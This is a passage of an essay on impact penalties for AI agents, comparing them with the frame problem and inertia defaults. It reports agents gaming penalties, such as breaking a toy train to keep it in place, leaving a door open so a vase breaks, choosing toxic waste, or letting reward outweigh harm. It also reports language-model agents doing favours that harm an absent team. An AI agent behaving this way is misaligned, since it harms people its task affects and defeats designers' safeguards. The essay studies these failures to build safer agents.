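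One recommendation is to cap the task reward but not the penalty. Otherwise, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might do any amount of damage if it could make enough paperclips to outweigh the penalty.

A strict penalty also prevents large *good* effects, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way to allow them. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each considers only what would happen if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss, so giving the right coordinate counts as low impact. Together their answers deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other.

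Lindner and colleagues describe several difficulties that remained in 2021. One is that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent is driving on a highway, the stepwise baseline is a car with nobody steering, so the agent is not penalized for a crash that would have happened anyway. Penalties also cause problems in sensitive environments, where an agent that could predict how its footsteps would alter next month's weather would be penalized whenever it moved. Better prediction therefore makes the agent less able to act, unless the deviation measure can distinguish a hurricane from a change in the weather that nobody minds.

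A penalty based only on the size of a change also ignores whether the change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight shuts down the plant and a low one still permits the toxic waste.

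The penalty's weight is hard to set. Based on their gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that someone might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and that the very next reduction might make it behave dangerously.

### Later work, including language-model agents

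*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Toryn Klassen, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues, examines how a plan in classical planning affects what other agents can still do. AUP, by contrast, considers only what the agent itself could still achieve. The paper translates the search for a plan that preserves other agents' abilities into a search for a minimum-cost plan, which existing planners can carry out.

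*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) explains more clearly what these penalties are for. In its model, an agent learns its true objective only after a delay and should meanwhile remain able to pursue a wide range of plausible objectives. This explains why the agent should preserve its options, but it assumes that someone will eventually tell it the true objective. Naiff and Goel's review *Low-impact agency* (2023) still found a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

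*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to agents built from language models. Several overseers compare each proposed action with a cautious alternative, and the penalty's weight adjusts automatically as the agent works.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favors for one another, including favors that harm an absent team. An explicit penalty for this harm reduced the share of favors that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success fell by the same seven points. Because the penalty targets a harm the researchers had already identified, it is closer to deducting points for a broken vase than to penalizing impact in general. The result therefore does not show that a general impact measure would work for such agents.

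*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat failed actions. It warns that an agent that keeps trying new actions may do more damage than one that gets stuck, and says that step limits and confirmation of side effects are still necessary.

### What the authors took from the frame problem

Several of these researchers cite the frame problem. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues called side effects "related to the frame problem" and cited McCarthy and Hayes. In their 2020 paper, they explained that the frame problem is to specify everything an action does not change, while the side effects problem is to consider everything an agent should not change. In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that "we face a frame problem" because designers cannot list everything they want an agent not to do. They cited the proceedings of a 1987 workshop on the frame problem. Lindner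 and colleagues took the comparison from Shah and colleagues.

These remarks all concern the length of a list, and none derives a baseline or a deviation measure from the inertia default. Krakovna and colleagues present relative reachability as an improvement on methods of *safe exploration*, which keep an agent able to return to its starting state while it learns. Neither Armstrong and Levinstein nor *Conservative Agency* cites work on the frame problem.

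Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, commented on a draft of the 2018 paper, and McIlraith had worked on indirect effects in the 1990s. These personal connections make some influence possible, but they do not show that ideas about inertia shaped the penalties, so calling the inertia default a precursor of the impact penalty only describes a resemblance.

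### How far the resemblance goes

The closest match is between the previous situation in the inertia default and the baseline in the impact penalty. The inertia default carries the values of fluents over from a situation s to do(a, s). A penalty with a stepwise baseline compares do(a, s) with do(∅, s), the result of doing nothing. If nothing else is happening, inertia implies that all fluents have the same values in do(∅, s) as in s, so the baseline is the previous state.

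An agent that reasons in logic would therefore need the inertia default, or successor state axioms, to work out its baseline. If the robot's description of moving left out collisions, it would predict an intact vase whether it walked or stood still. It would then compute a penalty of zero and break the vase. An impact penalty thus depends on a solution to the frame problem and cannot replace one.

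Both methods also go wrong when something changes by itself. A program that applies the inertia default to McCain's gears will wrongly predict that they keep turning when nothing drives them. Using the starting state as a baseline similarly treats the hands of a clock as if they would stay still without the agent. The remedies are also similar. McCain declares which fluents are inertial, and the inaction baseline requires a model of what happens without the agent.

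A program whose inertia default wrongly implies that a moving train will stay where it is only makes a false prediction, but an agent rewarded for keeping the train there can make the prediction true by stopping it. Shah and colleagues tested a penalty for changing the features of a room in which a toy train ran around a track. The agent immediately broke the train, because that kept it in the same place.

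Impact penalties and inertia defaults also differ in how they handle indirect effects. In the suitcase example, the logical problem was to determine whether lifting a latch opens the case or moves the other latch. A penalty cannot settle this, because it compares outcomes that the agent's model has already predicted. Once the model contains the right causal law, the penalty can include the open case without anyone listing it as a side effect.

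When effects are delayed, prediction is not the only difficulty. A good logical theory of the front door would predict that the vase breaks if the door stays open and survives if the agent closes it. The stepwise agent can predict both outcomes too, but it leaves the door open because of when it is penalized for the vase. The frame problem has no counterpart to this, since predicting a change does not require assigning a penalty for it to a particular action.

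Both methods depend on how someone describes the world, but the penalty depends on it more. The inertia default applies to each fluent separately, so a program never has to add up the changes. If a penalty counts changed features, properties like Fodor's fridgeons could result in a very large penalty for switching on a fridge.

The relative reachability penalty still depends on how we describe the room, because it counts states. Suppose our description also distinguishes three places where the robot can put the intact vase. There are now six states with an intact vase and two with a broken one, so the penalty for breaking it rises from ½ to ¾ of the weight. AUP depends on the auxiliary rewards instead. On most of the SafeLife tasks, it prevented fewer side effects with a reward based on a random projection of the screen than with the one from the neural network.

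Armstrong and Levinstein consider having an AI learn a general concept of low impact in one situation and apply it in another. The AI might learn a concept that fits every case so far but permits a nuclear war in the new situation. They compare this to Goodman's "grue" and report no easy way to exclude such concepts. This is one connection they draw to the older debate, but Goodman's problem is about induction, so it is not a link to the inertia default either.

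Inertia defaults and impact penalties differ mainly in what overrides them. An inertia default is an assumption about what *will* happen, and evidence overrides it. A program that assumes a vase will stay intact withdraws the assumption when new information shows that the robot is about to walk into the vase. It does so regardless of how much anyone wants the vase or how useful the shortcut is.

An impact penalty expresses a preference about what *should* happen, and the agent keeps that preference even when it is certain that the vase will break. Enough reward can outweigh the penalty. With a weight of 10, breaking the vase subtracts 5 from the robot's score. When each step subtracts 1, the shortcut saves 2, so the robot goes around. If each step subtracted 3, the shortcut would save 6, and the robot would knowingly break the vase.

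Circumscription has no way to weigh one change against another, so it left the two models of the Yale shooting story unranked. An impact penalty turns all changes into one number, so any two outcomes can be compared, but a large enough reward can then outweigh any harm whose penalty is bounded. For example, the relative reachability penalty can never exceed 1 at any step, so if the task reward is unlimited, it can outweigh the penalty for destroying everything in the room. Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* constraints avoid this problem by ruling out the harm whatever the reward.
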